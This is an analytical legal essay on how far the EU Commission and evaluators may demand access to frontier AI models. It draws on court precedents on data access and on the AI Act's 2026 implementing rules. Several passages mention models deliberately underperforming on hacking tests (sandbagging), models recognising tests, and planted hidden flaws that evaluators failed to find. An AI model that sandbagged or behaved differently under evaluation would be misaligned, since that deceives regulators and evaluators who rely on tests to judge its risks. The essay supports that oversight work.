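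This prediction rests on a handful of famous judgments, and lawyers tend to remember the cases that authorities lost. *Gauweiler* shows that an authority can win when it has documented its decision well. If a developer wins because the Commission gave inadequate reasons, the victory may also be brief, since the Commission could repeat the demand with a better explanation. Even so, a few months' delay could matter a good deal if the developer will soon replace the model being evaluated.

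A fuller explanation also requires evidence, which the Commission may not have. It could cite experiments to support a demand for fine-tuning access, but so far none to support a demand for a copy of the weights.

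## Court decisions on access to confidential data and software

No court seems to have decided yet how much of a frontier model a safety evaluator may see. But judges have ruled on demands for a company's whole server, its executives' emails, millions of conversations with ChatGPT, and the source code of forensic software. In most of these disputes, the holder of the material offered less than the other side wanted, so the rulings suggest which compromises judges accept.

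### Copying a whole server

The European Court of Human Rights' *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013) is the closest match to a demand for model weights. In March 2004, Norwegian tax auditors asked Bernh Larsen Holding to let them copy everything on a server that it shared with several other companies. The managing director gave them access, offered the passwords and explained where to find the company's own documents, but refused to let them take a copy. The parties compromised on a backup tape of 112,316 files, which the tax office kept in a sealed envelope while the companies' complaint was pending. Nobody disputed that only a small part of the tape was relevant to the audit. The rest included employees' private emails and the documents of companies that weren't under audit.

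The companies proposed two milder options, which were to let the auditors copy only the files the companies identified or to let them examine the server on site. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2007-01946-A* (2007), the companies argued that on-site inspection was entirely possible and that the authorities hadn't documented any real need for a copy. The Supreme Court ruled against them by four votes to one, and the European Court of Human Rights later did the same by five to two.

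The European court had good reason to reject the first option, because an audit checks what a taxpayer has reported, so the taxpayer can't be left to decide which files are relevant. The court was less thorough about inspection on the premises. Norway's government said that searching a large server there would take a very long time and be far less effective. The companies replied that search software had made the job easier, and that auditors took electronic documents away in fewer than one in ten on-site audits. The court didn't try to estimate how much the auditors would have missed by searching on the premises. It found the reasons for copying "relevant and sufficient" and went on to ask whether there were enough safeguards against abuse.

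The safeguards persuaded the majority. The tax office had announced the audit a year in advance and sealed the tape as soon as the companies complained. The companies could attend the opening, and the office had to send them its report, return irrelevant documents and delete the copy at the end. The majority also gave the authorities more latitude because the complainants were companies rather than individuals, and because their shared server made their files harder to separate. The two dissenting judges thought that a law allowing auditors to "review" archives didn't allow them to take a copy away. They also objected that no judge had approved the copying beforehand and that the auditors didn't have to give reasons for it.

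The court has been stricter about lawyers' files. In a case summarised in LawEuro's *Factsheet*, investigators examined all of a law office's data rather than only the data about the suspected lawyer's alleged victims. The court found that this went beyond what was necessary, because nobody had given particular reasons for such a wide search. In Norway, however, auditors' powers still reach further. Raa and Matre's *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal* reports that in April 2026 a committee of the Supreme Court held, by two votes to one, that auditors may sometimes copy a personal phone that is likely to contain business information.

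A regulator could cite *Bernh Larsen* to argue that it needs a copy of a model's weights because inspection on the developer's premises would be too slow. It could also compare a developer that never built a separate interface for activations to the companies in that case, which mixed their files on one server. But the tape in that case was a copy of ordinary business records, and the safeguards that satisfied the majority of the court would protect weights much less effectively.

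### Searching a company's emails

In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20, 2023), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, considered a search that was narrower than Norway's but much larger. The European Commission suspected Facebook, now Meta, of using its data to shut out competitors, and in March 2019 it asked for internal documents. Meta chose the search terms itself, and its lawyers decided which results were relevant. According to Alessi (2026), Meta submitted only a handful of documents, when the Commission had expected many more.

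The Commission then asked for every document containing certain search terms that particular employees had written or received. After months of negotiation, it cut the number of employees from 58 to 3 and revised the search terms. In May 2020 it adopted a new demand, with a possible penalty of €8 million a day for failing to comply. Meta was already challenging the demand in court when it handed over almost a million documents that August.

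Meta complained that some of the search terms, such as "big question" and "for free", turn up in conversations about anything. The court upheld them because each came from an email relevant to the investigation. "Big question" came from an email about whether to cut other companies off from Facebook's programming interfaces. The Commission only had to show that it could reasonably suppose the results would help it determine whether Meta had broken the law. Any keyword search produces irrelevant documents, so a large number of them didn't prove that a term was unnecessary.

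The court also refused to judge the demand as a whole. It would strike out a search term that was too vague and leave the others in force, and it reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application. A developer facing a long list of access demands should therefore object to each item separately. If the developer argued only that the list was excessive, it might lose even if half the items were unjustified.

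Meta proposed a less intrusive alternative in which its own lawyers would select the relevant documents and describe the sensitive ones without handing them over. The court rejected this because the lawyers might leave out something important and the Commission would have no way to check. A developer makes a similar offer when it proposes to run an evaluator's tests itself and pass on the results it considers relevant.

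Meta got better protection for some documents. In October 2020 the court's president suspended the Commission's demand for documents that had nothing to do with Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data, until the Commission set up a virtual data room for them. As few investigators as possible could enter, and an equal number of Meta's lawyers had to be present. The investigators would select documents, the lawyers could object before any were added to the file, and a Commission director would settle disagreements. Meta could also remove people's names at first, and the Commission could ask for them later if needed. The Commission had proposed a data room in May, so the president's order made an existing offer binding.

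The data room resembles a hosted interface for reading a model's activations, because the owner can watch what the other side opens and object before anything leaves. But Meta had to send the documents to the Commission, while a developer that hosts an interface keeps the weights. Supervision would also harm an evaluator with secret test questions more than it harmed the Commission, because the developer could see the questions. The Commission lost little when Meta's lawyers saw which private emails interested it.

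Meta appealed. In the parallel case about its Marketplace service, it complained that the judges should have assessed necessity overall (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-496/23 P*, 2024). It also wanted a filter for personal information in business documents, which the data room doesn't cover. Meta told the Court of Justice in November 2025 that investigators were "draining an ocean to catch a fish" (Crofts, *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands*, 2025). In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeals. He thought that judges can't assess necessity by numbers alone (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who don't appear to have ruled yet.

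### Vetted readers and open registers

Some disputes are more about who may see information than how much they may see. In 2018 the EU required member states to let anyone look up who really owns a company, in order to expose money laundering. The data included each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company. The company Sovim and an owner known as WM, who feared kidnapping and extortion, challenged Luxembourg's register.

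An earlier version of the EU rules was milder and opened the register of company owners only to people with a legitimate interest. The Commission said this phrase had been hard to define and that countries might apply it differently. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court of Justice replied that the difficulty of defining it didn't justify giving access to everyone. It struck down public access as a serious interference with privacy that went beyond what was strictly necessary. Once the data was public, anyone could store it and pass it on, and the owners could hardly defend themselves against misuse. The judges added that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest.

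Developers face a similar choice when deciding whether to give activations to approved evaluators or to any researcher who asks. The ruling supports limiting access to approved evaluators, although it concerned personal data, which gets stronger protection than a company's technology. A drawback, which also matters for evaluators, is that it is hard to look for patterns across a register if a reader must justify each search. *Le Monde* and other newspapers had done such research in 2021 by copying Luxembourg's open register in bulk. The EU responded with a 2024 directive that presumes journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest, so they need not prove a connection with a particular company. Developers could likewise approve an evaluator once for a type of research instead of judging every request.

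### Trade secrets and secret methods

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an unfavourable automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which did the check, said that disclosing more information would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law generally allowed companies to withhold information in that situation.

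The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used the personal data to reach the result, but not necessarily to the algorithm. The judges thought a complex formula would be no use to most people, and that it might help more to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company believed this explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much the customer could see. A national law couldn't exclude access in every case where a trade secret was at risk.

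If the same procedure applied to model access, a developer that called its activations a trade secret would have to show a regulator or judge what an interface would reveal, and would no longer decide the matter alone. This works only if the regulator or judge can understand what they are shown. A judge can tell fairly easily whether an explanation of a credit score gives away a formula, but would need an expert to tell whether a set of activations gives away a model's architecture.

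In the *SyRI* case, decided by a court in The Hague in 2020, the Dutch government refused to disclose its secret risk model even to the court. A group of civil rights organisations and a trade union had sued over SyRI, a system that combined government records to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the system could use 17 broad categories of data and that the risk model picked out people for investigation. The government also refused to disclose the model to parliament, because fraudsters might learn to avoid it.

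The group wanted to stop the system rather than inspect it, so the court didn't have to choose between levels of access. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it couldn't conclude that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate because the legislation was too opaque and hard to verify. It also objected that the state hadn't assessed the privacy risks of each project, and that the system might discriminate against poor people and immigrants. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree with the court about the lack of transparency, but note that the judgment is limited to the circumstances of this system.

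Evaluators have much the same reason for keeping their tests secret as the Dutch government had for its risk model. The *SyRI* ruling suggests that a regulator would struggle to defend a demand for access if it hid its method even from the judges. It would do better to show them the method in confidence, as *Dun & Bradstreet* requires of companies with trade secrets. Developers would likewise struggle to defend a claim that access is too dangerous if they won't explain why.

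### Proportionality in American lawsuits

American courts apply a proportionality rule of their own in civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand evidence from the other. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), the evidence must be relevant, not legally privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges consider six factors:

- the importance of the issues at stake;
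- the amount of money in dispute;
- how easily each side can get the relevant information;
- each side's resources;
- how important the evidence is for resolving the issues;
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

All of these factors except the third have a counterpart in the European test. The third favours the party that lacks the information, which would nearly always be the evaluator in a dispute over model access. The European test leaves this imbalance to the rules on burden of proof.

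The American rule also has no full necessity step. Another part of Rule 26 requires judges to limit discovery if the same information is available from a more convenient, cheaper or less burdensome source. But the judge weighs the six factors together, and a milder alternative doesn't automatically defeat a request. Judges can instead issue a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. Such an order might allow only outside lawyers and experts to read a trade secret, and the court can punish anyone who violates it.

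### Twenty million conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work for its users, but only OpenAI could check this in its conversation logs. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September, but the dispute over access to the logs continued.

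The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million and began removing details that could identify users. In October it proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She thought that the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order together protected users' privacy. Conversations that didn't reproduce any articles could also matter, because OpenAI was arguing fair use. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders. He found that she had weighed privacy properly and that the law didn't require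 her to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

Under a strict necessity test, OpenAI could have argued that a smaller sample would be enough. If OpenAI's own figure is right, 0.01 per cent of the 20 million conversations, or about 2,000, are relevant. The standard error of that count is about √2,000, or 45, so the plaintiffs could estimate the true rate to within roughly 2 per cent of its value. With a sample of 1 million, they would expect 100 relevant conversations and a standard error of 10, or 10 per cent. The smaller sample would expose 19 million fewer conversations but give a less precise estimate. Whether that estimate is precise enough depends on what the court has to decide.

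Searching the sample would have protected users far better, since OpenAI would have handed over perhaps a few thousand conversations. But the plaintiffs would have had to trust their opponent's search. Meta's offer had the same weakness. Removing names doesn't completely protect users, because people describe themselves in conversation. In 2006, *New York Times* reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her search queries, which AOL had released with a number in place of her name.

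Evaluators studying how people misuse a model face the same question when a developer offers them its own count of violations instead of a sample of conversations. These rulings support giving them a sample with identifying details removed. However, the plaintiffs were pursuing a legal claim and had a judge to enforce the protective order, while evaluators working under a voluntary agreement have only a contract.

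### A secured room for training data

The same copyright disputes led to a more cautious arrangement for OpenAI's training data. Authors suing in California wanted to know whether the data contained their books. In September 2024 they agreed with OpenAI on a protocol that let their lawyers and experts search the data in a secured room, on a computer not connected to any network. Visitors had to show identification and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes on a computer that OpenAI provided, but couldn't copy the training data into them.

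This is the less intrusive option in practice, and both sides chose it without a judge's ruling. An evaluator could search the data for dangerous biology papers in the same way.

In the New York case, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs two virtual machines on which to search the data. In November 2024, after the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and file names. The lawyers said they had to redo a good deal of the work, but had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the plaintiffs had requested. Evaluators who work on a developer's machines should have the right to keep a backup of their results, because losing 150 hours of work could end an evaluation when the model's release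 is only a week away.

### Reading the source code of forensic software

*State v. Pickett*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2021, is closer to the debate about black-box testing. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder, based partly on DNA from a gun and a ski mask. The DNA came from several people, so the laboratory used TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely a particular person is to have contributed to a mixture. Pickett's lawyers wanted an expert to examine the program's source code before the court accepted the results.

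The program's maker, Cybergenetics, argued that testing the program's results was a better way to check it than reading its code. The code had about 170,000 lines, and the company's founder estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The company offered to let an expert look at the code under supervision and take handwritten notes if the expert accepted $1 million in liability for a breach. The expert considered those terms unworkable, and the trial judge refused to order anything more.

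The appeals court reversed that decision and ordered the prosecution to provide the source code and related documents under a protective order. It noted that similar programs had passed validation tests before outsiders read their code and found faults. It told judges to consider how well experts had supported the need for the code, how specific the request was, and how a protective order could safeguard the company's property. With such an order available, the company's commercial interests couldn't outweigh a defendant's right to challenge the evidence in a murder trial.

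*Pickett* supports evaluators' claim that queries can't rule out a hidden flaw, but a model's weights are harder to read than a program's code. An expert can sometimes find the faulty line in a program, whereas evaluators would need tools to interpret the weights, and the experiments with planted flaws showed how unreliable these tools can be. Pickett also faced prison, which made the court much more willing to intrude on a company's secrets than it might be for a general safety test.

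American judges don't always think a protective order is enough. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), another copyright case, Viacom wanted the source code for Google's search engine to check whether YouTube treated infringing videos differently. Viacom offered to keep the code confidential, but the judge refused the request because the code had taken more than a thousand person-years to develop, a leak could do Google catastrophic harm, and Viacom's theory was speculative. In the same ruling, he ordered YouTube to hand over its records of which users had watched which videos. The parties later agreed to disguise the users' identities.

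The judge's refusal to give Viacom access to Google's search code is probably the most useful precedent for a developer. The code was so valuable that the judge wouldn't rely on a promise of secrecy to protect it, and the weights of a frontier model are similarly valuable. An evaluator would need better evidence than Viacom had that the secret material would reveal something important, and no such evidence exists yet for a copy of the weights.

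### Changing the mode of access

The table lists the milder option in each dispute and what happened.

| Dispute | Milder option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernh Larsen* | Companies pick the files, or auditors inspect on site | Full copy, with safeguards |
| *Meta* | Meta's lawyers pick the documents | Full search, with a data room for some private documents |
| *WM and Sovim* | Access for people with a legitimate interest | Public access struck down |
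| *Dun & Bradstreet* | An explanation without the algorithm | Authority or court sees the secrets and decides |
| *SyRI* | None at issue | Legislation found unlawful |
| ChatGPT logs | OpenAI searches the sample | Whole sample, without identifying details |
| OpenAI's training data | Searches in a secured room | The parties agreed to this |
| *Pickett* | Supervised reading with handwritten notes | Source code under a protective order |
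| *Viacom* | Source code kept confidential | Source code refused |

In six of the nine disputes, access went ahead or could go ahead under conditions on who saw the material and how. *WM and Sovim* could count as a seventh, since the court left room for access by vetted readers. These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often typical disputes end this way. Judges could often protect secrets by changing how access was given, which left them less need to decide whether secrecy mattered more than the inquiry.

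Courts seldom designed the access conditions themselves. Norwegian regulations already provided for the sealed envelope, the Commission suggested the data room, and OpenAI offered to remove its users' details. A court therefore has a good chance of adopting a workable interface that a developer proposes, while a developer that proposes nothing may have to accept the other side's terms. But the proposal shouldn't let the developer choose the evidence, because judges rejected such offers from the Norwegian companies, Meta and OpenAI.

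### When a copy can't be recalled

Most of these safeguards depend on the recipient being able to return or delete the material and on a court being able to punish anyone who misuses it. Both conditions may fail for a copy of a model's weights. A judge can fine an evaluator who breaks a protective order, but not a foreign hacker who steals the weights from the evaluator's computer. Pickett's expert balked at a liability of $1 million, and no non-profit evaluator could compensate a developer for a model worth billions.

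Leaked documents can't be recalled either. The Commission took its search terms from Facebook emails that had been under seal in a Californian lawsuit. In November 2018 a British parliamentary committee compelled the founder of the company suing Facebook to hand over the emails during a visit to London, and it published a selection in December. The leak embarrassed Facebook and led to an investigation, but readers of the emails could only learn what Facebook had done. A thief could use a model's weights to harm people who weren't parties to the case, and the developer couldn't accept that risk on their behalf.

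The order of events in *Bernh Larsen* would be especially risky for weights. The tax office took the tape first and kept it for almost six years while the parties argued. Suppose that a stored copy of a model has a 1 per cent chance of theft each year. Over *T* years the chance is

1 − 0.99^*T*

which comes to about 6 per cent over six years, and about 0.1 per cent over six weeks. A sealed envelope kept the tax inspectors from reading the companies' emails, but a thief who wanted the weights would simply take the envelope. A court that was unsure whether an evaluator needed a copy should therefore leave the weights with the developer until it had decided, and order the developer to preserve that version of the model in the meantime.

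## The European Commission's power to demand access to models

The European Commission could soon face the same choice as Norway's tax auditors, between copying everything and inspecting it where it is. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand access to general-purpose models, and the detailed rules list model weights among the things it may ask for. Several of these provisions contain parts of the proportionality test, but they are worded differently and don't all set the same limit.

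### From questions to access

The AI Office usually starts with technical talks with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires the developer to keep, and for any other information "necessary" to assess whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request for information it needs for its own work, but only if access is "necessary and proportionate". Articles 91 and 92 don't use the word "proportionate" anywhere else.

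Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do this to assess whether the developer complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, which are the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act allows these investigations "in particular following" an alert from the scientific panel, so the AI Office can probably act without one, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an alert as necessary.

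The compliance ground includes a small necessity test, because the AI Office must find that documents aren't enough before it asks for the model. The systemic-risk ground has no such condition, nor an exhaustion rule like the ones for high-risk systems. Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model has a hidden ability to exploit software flaws. It must request the developer's records first if it is checking whether the developer tested for this properly, but it can request access at once if it is checking whether the model poses a systemic risk. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many evaluations would fit either ground, and the Commission has a reason to choose the systemic-risk ground. A developer could still argue that the general principle of proportionality applies to both, and that access isn't necessary when documents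 would have answered the question.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before requesting access, but it doesn't have to. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. A request for information must state a purpose but not separate reasons, so the Commission has to justify a request for access more fully. Those reasons will matter if the developer challenges the request in court.

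### Data that is strictly necessary

The strongest limit is in Article 78(2), a confidentiality provision. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, they must also protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published an argument that this limit sets too high a bar for regulators because the Act never defines "strictly necessary". The missing definition is a problem, but it could help either regulators or developers. The Court of Justice applied the same phrase strictly in its rulings on data retention and company registers, but it would probably be less strict if a developer relied on its business secrets.

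It's also unclear what counts as data. If the Commission takes a copy of a model's weights, it has plainly obtained data, so it must show that it strictly needs the copy and must delete it afterwards. If its staff run tests on a model that stays on the developer's servers, they obtain the results but arguably not the weights. On that reading, Article 78(2) restricts copying the weights much more than testing the model through a hosted interface.

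### What the Commission can ask for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the access power works. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 requires each access decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the deadline. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, cite legal certainty and proportionality as the reasons for this requirement.

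The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include:

- programming interfaces and internal access;
- source code and weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- inspecting and changing the state of the system while using the model;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The list isn't exhaustive. It also doesn't separate the depth of access from the way access is provided. "Access to model weights" could mean a copy in Brussels or a supervised session on the developer's premises. The regulation doesn't say which, so the Commission has to specify this in the conditions of each decision.

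A decision can also set minimum technical requirements, which matter because a slow interface can greatly delay an evaluation. Suppose evaluators want to run 10,000 attempts at hacking tasks, each 50,000 tokens long, for a total of 500 million tokens. This would take about 6 days at 1,000 tokens a second, but 58 days at 100. A developer could formally comply with a demand for access and still make the evaluation useless, so Article 2 also forbids constraints that materially impede it.

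The Commission can order the developer to disable logging of the evaluators' activity "to the extent necessary" to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. An evaluator could then use a hosted interface without revealing its test questions to the developer.

If the AI Office suspected that a model deliberately underperforms in hacking tests, a careful decision might give testing that suspicion as its purpose. It would demand permission to fine-tune a separate instance of the model on the developer's servers, at a stated speed and with no record of the Office's prompts. The experiments on sandbagging support that demand, but they wouldn't support adding the full training data or a copy of the weights. If the Commission added them anyway, the developer could compare each item with the stated purpose.

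### What changed between March and July

The Commission published a draft of these rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of it, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises the rest.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
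|---|---|---|
| Link between access and aim | None stated | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | An item in the list | Still included, but access "is not limited to" it |
| What the developer must provide | Access in a timely and effective way | Access without undue delay to all elements "necessary to achieve the objectives" in Article 92(1) |
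| Logging | Developer may have to "disable and remove" it | Developer may have to "disable" it |
| Real-time data sharing | Commission decides the method | Commission still decides, but may first invite the developer to propose others |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Each expert must declare them |
| Reply to preliminary findings before a fine | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

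The first change is closer to a suitability test than a necessity test, because it doesn't require the Commission to consider whether less access would be enough. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The Commission adopted the reference to objectives but replaced "necessary and proportionate" with "appropriate".

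In the third row, "necessary" mainly defines the developer's duty, which is to open every element the evaluation needs. One can also read it as a limit, since it gives the Commission no claim to elements it doesn't need. This limit is weak because the objectives in Article 92(1) include investigating systemic risk, and almost any part of a model could help with that. A developer would do better to rely on the narrower purpose the Commission must state in its request.

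The clearest necessity test in Article 2 is the one on logging, which was already in the draft. The final text drops "and remove", which makes the rule slightly milder because a developer can presumably leave its logging software in place and switch it back on later. The change to employee-level access is stricter, because it rules out an argument developers might have made under the draft, that the Commission could see no more than the company's own staff.

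These differences matter less than they would in a contract, because an implementing regulation can't override the AI Act or the Charter. A demand for data must still be strictly necessary, and any interference with the developer's rights must be proportionate. The vague wording mostly affects how much the Commission has to write down before it makes a demand.

### Appointed experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through the EU's procurement rules, or directly from the scientific panel. They must stay independent throughout the appointment, keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security. The strict-necessity limit and the duty to delete data apply to them too.

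When the Commission judges an evaluator's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments for the evaluators who know the most about deep access. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire all made arrangements with OpenAI in November 2026, and each may need to explain them if it wants an appointment in 2027. The Commission only has to consider such ties, so they don't automatically disqualify an evaluator.

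Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, Uuk (2026) proposed a compromise in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Because so few people are qualified, past ties wouldn't count against an expert until August 2028, after which stricter rules would apply. He also wanted experts to wait 12 months before taking a job with a developer. The Commission adopted neither idea. Without a waiting period, an expert could study one company's model and then join its competitor, still bound by confidentiality but remembering the model's internals.

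The final text lets developers object to an appointed expert by submitting reasoned observations. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had complained that developers couldn't formally challenge an expert, even though they might know of ties the Commission had missed. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria, which is a demanding standard for a company whose weights are at stake.

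CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to verify every expert's security. The final text requires the Commission to assess whether the expert has security protocols or access to them, but sets no minimum level of security. This gap affects the balancing step, because model weights are easiest to steal from the least secure place that holds a copy.

### The consultation, step by step

The respondents mostly argued about the access powers as a whole. Their arguments are easier to judge when matched to the four steps, since several are strong at one step and irrelevant at another. The two trade associations had an obvious interest in lighter rules. BSA (2026) represents software companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

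*Legitimate aim.* BSA argued that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model but not intervene in it, and wanted the Commission to inspect the system's state without modifying it. The Commission rightly kept both "inspect" and "modify", because changing a model can be a way of evaluating it, as in Anthropic's steering experiments. BSA had a better point about live models, since an evaluator's changes could reach customers, but the Commission can address this by working on a separate instance.

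*Suitability.* Uuk supported access to weights and infrastructure because some systemic risks don't show up in tests through an interface. He cited METR's evaluation of o3, which METR said was not robust to sandbagging. That example supports letting evaluators see the model's reasoning, but it isn't evidence that they need its weights. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments would have supported his case better, though they don't show that evaluators need their own copy of the weights either. Uuk also asked for access to model versions without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention these versions, but employee-level access should include them if the developer's staff have them.

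BSA thought source code would add nothing of value. This fails as a general objection because the AI Act lists source code as a means of access, but it could succeed in a particular case. For example, the code that delivers a model to customers reveals very little about whether the model can help someone make a weapon, though it might reveal whether a promised safeguard is switched on.

BSA also pointed out that many models run on other companies' cloud services, where the developer may have no right to give others access. A demand that the developer can't carry out contributes nothing to the evaluation, so it should fail this step too. The final text still refers to hosting infrastructure without specifying whose. The dispute over weights doesn't apply to models with published weights, because the Commission can download them.

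Both associations made their strongest arguments on necessity. CCIA Europe wanted access to the model to be a last resort, with programming interfaces preferred over deeper access. It relied on the condition that information must be insufficient, and on Article 78(2). The insufficiency condition supports this position only when the Commission is checking compliance. Article 78(2) applies more widely, but it requires the Commission to request as little data as necessary, not to try every less intrusive method first. A strict last-resort rule could mean spending weeks on queries that a model recognises as tests.

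BSA objected that the draft had no necessity test connecting the scope of access to its purpose. The criticism was fair, and the phrase "appropriate to the objectives" only partly addresses it. BSA then claimed that interfaces with audit trails, joint testing or secure environments could fully achieve the AI Office's aims. No one has shown that these alternatives would be enough, or that a copy of the weights would reveal more.

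Even if BSA is right, its proposal to delete every reference to third-party access to weights goes too far. BSA's objection is about custody of the weights, and an evaluator who fine-tunes a model in a secure room leaves them in the developer's custody. A rule that the weights must normally stay with the developer would have met that objection and still allowed such tests.

BSA also wanted the structured dialogue to be compulsory, so that the AI Office would learn about less intrusive options before demanding access. This is probably its best proposal. The dialogue would take little effort, and without it a court might ask why the Commission overlooked an interface that the developer would have offered. The requirement would need exceptions for urgent cases and for tests that only work if the developer doesn't expect them.

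Whether the logging rule is proportionate also depends on whether it is necessary. Uuk called it "welcome and proportionate" because a developer could otherwise use logs to watch the Commission's tests and adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that disabling logs conflicts with the developer's duty under Article 55 to protect its most capable models from attack. BSA added that a developer without logs can't verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose, and suggested a jointly agreed logging protocol.

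The developer needs to log who connected, when, and how much data left its servers, while the Commission needs to keep its prompts and the model's replies hidden from the developer. A developer could meet both needs by logging connections and data volume but not prompts and replies. It would still notice if someone tried to extract a terabyte of weights. Since the rule allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as necessary, an order to switch off both kinds of logging would be hard to defend if this arrangement were available.

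*Balancing.* BSA said that the risks of giving access to weights "outweigh any investigatory benefit", citing theft, trade secrets, and the precedent for governments with weaker security or less respect for the law. Theft is a serious danger if the developer hands over a copy of the weights, but inspection on the developer's premises avoids most of it. "Any" is also too strong, because it would make the size of the risk under investigation irrelevant. The precedent is harder to assess. An authoritarian government doesn't need the EU's permission to demand weights, though a developer might find it more awkward to refuse after agreeing in Europe.

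Uuk also did little to weigh competing interests. He gave a good reason for the logging rule but didn't discuss how it might weaken security. He did want the time allowed for an evaluation to match the model's complexity and risk, which is a proportionality argument in the evaluators' favour. The final text sets a deadline for providing access but no minimum length for the evaluation.

### What the Code of Practice offers private evaluators

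A private evaluator has these powers only if the Commission appoints it. Other evaluators have to rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, but Meta declined.

Signatories to the Code's safety chapter commit to involving independent outside evaluators. Under Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release, they promise these evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards, with an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe. According to BSA, the developer can provide this access through an interface, on its premises or on secure hardware, and needn't provide the weights. The promise therefore covers two of the kinds of access that were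 useful in the experiments, but Apollo couldn't use it to insist on activations.

BSA wanted the Commission to accept the same limits as the Code describes. The comparison is weak because the Code covers what a developer offers to outsiders with no public authority, while the Commission's experts work for a stated purpose and under statutory secrecy. A better reason to follow the Code's approach is that it separates how evaluators get access from how much they can access. This shows that they can work with quite sensitive versions of a model without taking anything away with them.

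The AI Office is also deciding who should count as a suitable evaluator. On 15 July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed its plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence from developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports support for the plan along with some concerns. A scoring system could spare developers from vetting each evaluator from scratch, but a high score wouldn't determine how much access the evaluator gets.

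### Enforcement by December 2026

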